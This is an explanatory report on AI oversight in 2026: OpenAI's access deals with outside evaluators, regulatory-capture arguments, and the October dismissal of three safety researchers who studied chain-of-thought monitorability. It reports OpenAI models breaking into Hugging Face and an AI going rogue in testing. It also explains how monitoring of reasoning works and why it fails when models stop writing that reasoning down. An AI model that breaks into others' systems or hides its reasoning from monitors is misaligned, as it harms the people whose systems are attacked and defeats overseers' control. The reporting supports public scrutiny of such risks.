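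Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule gives OpenAI considerable control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it, though there is a case for it, since an employee can be mistaken and a published report is hard to correct.

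OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who runs the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the scheme, but noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September promise. Others remembered the promise, including the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, who demanded that the company keep it.

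### Where things stood in December

| Request or promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US support for international work on pacing tools | The White House had instead agreed voluntary commitments with six American companies |
| OpenAI's pause in training | It delayed some work over the summer, but training of a stronger model began on 28 August |
| Employee-like access for evaluators at OpenAI | Four organisations had signed agreements for narrower access |
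| Outside safety auditors at the six companies | Companies due to hire them by 31 December |
| Control standards and board reviews at the six companies | Due in January 2027 |
| Amodei's proposed law | Still a proposal |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates for auditors and reviews, which count as promises until the companies meet them. OpenAI's agreements with the four evaluators count as a written change because Apollo has published its own account of the terms. The change is smaller than the one Altman promised, and it is a pilot, with Apollo's part lasting only four months.

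In early November, METR, an outside evaluator, published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR says the report raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies were to automated development, and some people called for new regulation in response.

The signatories made the least progress on their actual request, which was for an international effort. The accord was an agreement between the White House and American companies. Its audits might eventually help to verify a slowdown, because a government enforcing one would need to know what was happening inside each company. That would be a modest start on the technical tools. The accord does nothing about China, which critics of the statement had raised immediately. The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

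### Who else was pushing

The companies' leaders were moving towards outside testing before their staff wrote anything. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on 16 July, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark says everyone at the frontier agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory safety testing on 27 July, the day before the statement.

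They also had a practical reason to want rules. That summer the Trump administration had restricted new models with little explanation. Anthropic had to suspend two of them for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A company in that position might well prefer predictable tests to sudden orders from officials.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. By 29 July OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate, and their independent report appeared on 26 August. OpenAI had therefore started giving outsiders access to sensitive evidence well before Coxon resigned.

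Lawmakers pressed the companies to do more. Casar (2026), a congressman from Texas, told Altman on 2 September that his answers about the incident were "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the models' logs. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own, and Casar objected in a similar letter that outsiders could not evaluate the company's assurances while it withheld the evidence. That week the New York State Assembly (2026) published a joint appeal in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a way to pace development.

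On 9 September, three days before Altman's promise, Blumenthal (2026), a senator from Connecticut, asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Altman's commitment to wider access addressed that question much more directly than it addressed Coxon's complaint, which was about speed. Anthropic's pledge also put pressure on OpenAI, which could hardly offer outsiders less than its main rival did.

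Coxon's resignation came four days before Altman's promise and reached an enormous audience, so it may have hastened the promise, but it is hard to claim more than that. An anonymous remark to a reporter also helped. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who had told Time that the incident looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator used that remark to demand a list of every such case, a request that OpenAI would find difficult to avoid.

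The companies' planned share sales gave them reasons both to accept outside scrutiny and to keep releasing products. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing in June, and by September was reportedly aiming for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing for a listing at above $1 trillion. A company that wants investors' trust has good reason to invite evaluators in after its models have broken into other people's computers, but much less reason to delay the products that justify its price. Roughly in line with those incentives, the companies agreed to audits and assessments fairly readily but slowed their training only a little.

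### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics attributed the chief executives' new caution to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. The largest AI companies can afford auditors, lawyers and secure offices for evaluators. Small competitors may not be able to, so requiring all developers to have them could protect the leaders from competition. Chen makes this argument about the September accord, and reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to pass safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competitive pressure. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase "regulatory capture" about Amodei's November plan.

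Some of the July signatories had reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposed regulatory capture and was wary of how governments might use the technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and that he had signed partly so that people could design a better proposal before a crisis.

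The charge of self-interest is more plausible against executives than against ordinary employees, because an executive who helps write the rules can gain from them directly. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity. Hubinger and Marks told the public, a few weeks before a possible listing, that their employer had no plan for controlling the technology it was racing to build, a statement unlikely to raise its share price. But sincere employees can still be useful to a company with other motives, and most of the signatories hold equity that would gain value if regulation kept competitors out.

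How the rules work matters more than anyone's motives. A requirement for evaluators that applied only above a very high level of computing power would mostly burden the companies that proposed it, while a licence for every developer of a capable model would burden their smaller rivals. Amodei's November proposals have the merit of targeting the leading companies. Slowing those companies could still preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top, unless the delay also gave others time to catch up.

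## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The report came 19 days after Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. They said they had been doing their jobs and that the dismissals might make colleagues afraid to do theirs.

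### What the three worked on

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can follow an AI model's reasoning. Most leading models write their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or an automated monitor can read this text and may catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Researchers call a model "monitorable" if its reasoning can be checked this way. This kind of monitoring fails if the model reasons in numbers inside the network, because there is no text to read.

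Before joining OpenAI, all three had helped start a paper by researchers from across the industry that described monitorability as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why monitorability had dropped in the Astra models. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and worked on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable. Both helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to help.

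Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Korbak and colleagues credit her with coining the term "pacing", as used in the July statement that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. OpenAI had also endorsed that statement, so her support for pacing is unlikely to explain her dismissal.

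Work on monitorability was bound to cause trouble over secrets. Monitorability depends partly on a model's architecture, the basic design of the network, which is among a company's most valuable secrets. But the researchers needed to talk to people elsewhere, because a company will be reluctant to give up a design that makes its models stronger if its rivals are free to use it.

### OpenAI's account

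OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it wrote on X that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

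According to a later Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI treated a 1 September article in The Information as a possible leak and looked for its source. The article described a design in Astra that reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible. The investigation also reported that later that month OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

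OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It reportedly found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

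OpenAI had reason to be nervous. A few weeks earlier, authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A rival that learned how Astra worked could also copy it.

The disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence, however. Someone leaking secrets might well use them, but so do many security-conscious people who aren't leaking anything. The setting also deletes the messages that would have shown what was discussed.

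### The researchers' answers

The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. That is a plausible argument that they had no motive to leak to The Information, but OpenAI could accept it and still object to what they told Greenblatt.

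Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their joint letter, the three researchers added that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. OpenAI had invited METR in, so he must have had permission to tell it some things. If he is right about the reason for his dismissal, the dispute is about what else he said or how he said it.

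Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he was coordinating his work on monitorability with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's "near-term interests".

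Wang's case was different. She says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. If that is the whole story, dismissing her was very harsh. OpenAI's talk of a pattern suggests the company thinks there was more.

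| Researcher | What the researcher acknowledges | What is in dispute | What OpenAI had not made public by late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communicating closely with METR | Whether he broke any policy | What he did wrong, and whether it involved METR |
| Balesni | Sharing edited material with outsiders | Whether the material was still sensitive, and whether he had approval | What the material was and who received it |
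| Wang | Opening a sensitive email sent to an executive | Whether this justified dismissal | Any other violations |

Employers seldom discuss individual dismissals in public, partly because they could be sued. OpenAI may also be unable to describe the information without revealing it. But the company made a serious accusation against three named people, and outsiders cannot check it.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. This gives OpenAI a possible motive for retaliation, but it doesn't rule out that the researchers broke company rules. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the dismissals were fair.

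### The letter of 8 October

The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to two other bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They chose these bodies because they hold responsibility for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They did not ask for their jobs back. They recommended that OpenAI:

- keep Altman's promise of access for outside evaluators, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing what auditors can see;
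- preserve the monitorability of its models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety depends on it;
- publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

The recommendation on monitorability would require the biggest sacrifice from OpenAI, because it could mean giving up a design that makes the company's models better. But the three researchers and the company agreed about the danger, at least in public. The three could quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had said publicly that monitorability was "fragile" and getting worse, and that OpenAI wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable designs.

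They also argued that unclear rules silence the people who remain. If OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Safety staff see risks before anyone else and rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them, so if staff became afraid to talk to those experts, some dangers might go unaddressed. Rumours were making this worse, including one about a shared board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them.

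Even if all three researchers broke a rule, their colleagues cannot learn to follow it without knowing what it was. OpenAI's best answer is that its policies were already clear, which would leave staff much less to guess about. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have clear general rules on secrecy and still be improvising the rules for an unprecedented investigation.

### What OpenAI did next

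OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo and its public statement of 9 October. In the statement, it denied punishing anyone for speaking out, but this denial did not establish rules for contact with outsiders.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, including METR, so the three researchers' fear that it would end that partnership did not come true. They had more reason to fear narrower access. The letter probably had little to do with the agreements, since Altman had made his promise before the dismissals.

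The limits on which employees may talk to Apollo are at least the kind of rule the researchers wanted OpenAI to write down, since employees now know what is allowed on that project. But the limits are far more restrictive than the open dialogue the three were defending, and they don't cover whether an employee may message a friend at another safety group.

OpenAI also kept working on monitoring. On 29 October it said that its new monitors, in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had said in August that its monitors would read the models' reasoning, and any that do will become less useful if future models stop writing that reasoning down.

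### Lawmakers and a warning before the break-in

Congressman Greg Casar, who had already criticised OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face incident, called the dismissals "outrageous" and said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) accused Altman of calling for a slowdown in the name of safety while allegedly firing the people hired to provide it.

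On the day OpenAI announced the monitoring result, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

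The lawmakers also cited an earlier warning reported by The New York Times. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned this when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If the report is accurate, the two employees used the internal channel as companies ask people to, and it failed. That helps explain why a safety researcher might value outside contacts, though it does not show that Korbak, Wang or Balesni were right to do whatever OpenAI says they did.

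Like the senators' letters of 2024, the questions had no legal force. California's attorney general, who had more power, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents in the week of the dismissals and sued the company in November. The lawsuit concerns the break-in, but it might eventually reveal what employees told their managers beforehand.

### David Robinson's resignation

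Another safety employee, David Robinson, resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had led transparency work on the safety team, and he explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his central charge, that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he thought that trial and error made failures inevitable and that the stakes were rising as the technology became more capable. As an example, he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

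OpenAI has long defended releasing models gradually, arguing that it can learn from small failures before they become large ones. Engineers made aircraft safe in a similar way. This works when the failures stay small and someone notices them in time. OpenAI failed to act on early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, which supports Robinson's side of the argument.

Robinson, like Leike in 2024, left and spoke out. He chose when to leave and explained himself in a national magazine. Korbak, Wang and Balesni first had to answer an accusation, so anything they said about safety could look like self-defence.

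### The Aschenbrenner precedent

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". The closest precedent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom the company dismissed in April 2024 for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Balesni, also a safety researcher, had sent material to outsiders too and said it contained nothing sensitive.

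According to thezvi, Aschenbrenner had also written a memo about the need for better security at OpenAI. He said he received a formal warning after sharing it with members of the board. OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and in 2026 it similarly said that the dismissals were not about speaking out. In both cases the company had a legitimate interest in secrecy and had recently been under pressure from the employees to do something differently, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether it dismissed them for a genuine leak or for being a nuisance.

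When OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, it had no public commitment to let outside evaluators into the company. By 2026, however, Korbak was dealing with an evaluator that OpenAI itself had appointed, so the company had more need to tell staff which contacts it allowed. The three researchers dismissed in 2026 were also freer to respond, because OpenAI had dropped its standard non-disparagement clauses in May 2024. They published their criticism about a week after losing their jobs, and their letter mentions no threat to their equity.

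### Did OpenAI break its promises, or the law?

OpenAI told senators in 2024 that its employee handbook forbade retaliation against people who raised concerns, and under its 2026 policy, raising safety concerns is part of its mission. If OpenAI's account of the dismissals is true, it kept those promises, because they don't protect safety researchers from being fired for breaking its rules on information.

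Even if the researchers' account is true, it is hard to show that OpenAI broke its promises not to retaliate. Korbak and Balesni describe ordinary work with outside experts, which they thought the company had approved. They do not say they were punished for reporting a concern. A promise not to retaliate protects someone who files a complaint, but it may do little for someone who gets into trouble for talking to a colleague at another organisation. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it fully protected employees who went to outsiders when internal channels failed, but the researchers do not say they went to outsiders for that reason.

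The procedure is easier to criticise. If Korbak is right that he received only an oral explanation, and if OpenAI never put the allegation about the board-level memo to any of the three, they had little chance to correct a mistake. Written reasons and an independent appeal would also have helped OpenAI, which could then have cited more than its own account.

Whistleblower law probably wouldn't protect the disclosures. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that California protects employees who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A good argument for his view is that regulators have legal duties to protect secrets, whereas an employee who may choose any private recipient could choose a careless one. But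 without such a law, employees wouldn't have the route to independent experts that the right-to-warn signatories had asked for.

The researchers could still have a claim based on what they said internally. All three worked on safety, so SB 53 may well cover them. If, for example, Balesni had warned an executive that an unmonitorable model posed a catastrophic danger, and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. The case would depend on whether he had reported a specific danger or only argued for a better policy.

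### How a dismissal can silence other people

A justified dismissal should deter misconduct, and OpenAI presumably wants its staff to be more careful with secrets. But colleagues can't tell whether these dismissals were justified, and they can see that three people who worked on safety and talked to outsiders are gone. Wang thought they would take the message to be "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

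Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that the three researchers broke a clear rule she would never break. She thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI dismissed them for conversations like hers, and that if it did, she has a 10% chance of being dismissed if she continues. Her overall risk is only 2%, but if she has $5 million in unvested equity, the expected cost is $100,000, and she gains nothing personally from the conversations. She may well stop having them, even though she mostly believes the company.

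If OpenAI had said which rule the three broke, other employees could have followed that rule and otherwise carried on as before. The vaguer the explanation, the more people avoid harmless behaviour to be safe. The request to unlock personal phones could have an even wider effect, because it may make employees doubt whether they can speak privately to a journalist or an outside adviser.

So far there is little evidence that this has happened. The three said that former colleagues had become afraid. They were well placed to know, but they also had an interest in saying so. Events after Aschenbrenner's dismissal suggest that the effect may not last. Five months later, 15 current OpenAI employees publicly supported a bill their company opposed, and by 2026 the three researchers considered close work with outsiders a normal part of their jobs. But signing a statement carries a different risk from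 discussing a model's design, and people may stop doing one while continuing the other.

Better evidence would come from comparing the months before October 2026 with the months after. OpenAI could publish the number of safety concerns that employees report, or repeat an anonymous survey asking whether they feel able to raise them. Outside evaluators could record how often staff decline to talk. Researchers could count the papers that OpenAI's safety staff write with people elsewhere, although papers take months to appear.

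None of these measures would be conclusive alone. Reports could fall because the company had fixed its problems, or rise because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed people. Publications could fall for reasons unrelated to the dismissals. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo was already complaining to Fortune of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and of the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff over what they could publish. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be useful comparisons because they face many of the same outside pressures. If contact with outside researchers fell sharply at OpenAI and held steady at the other two, the dismissals would be a likely cause, unless the new rules for evaluators explained it. If it fell at all three, a shared cause would be more likely, such as tighter security across the industry.
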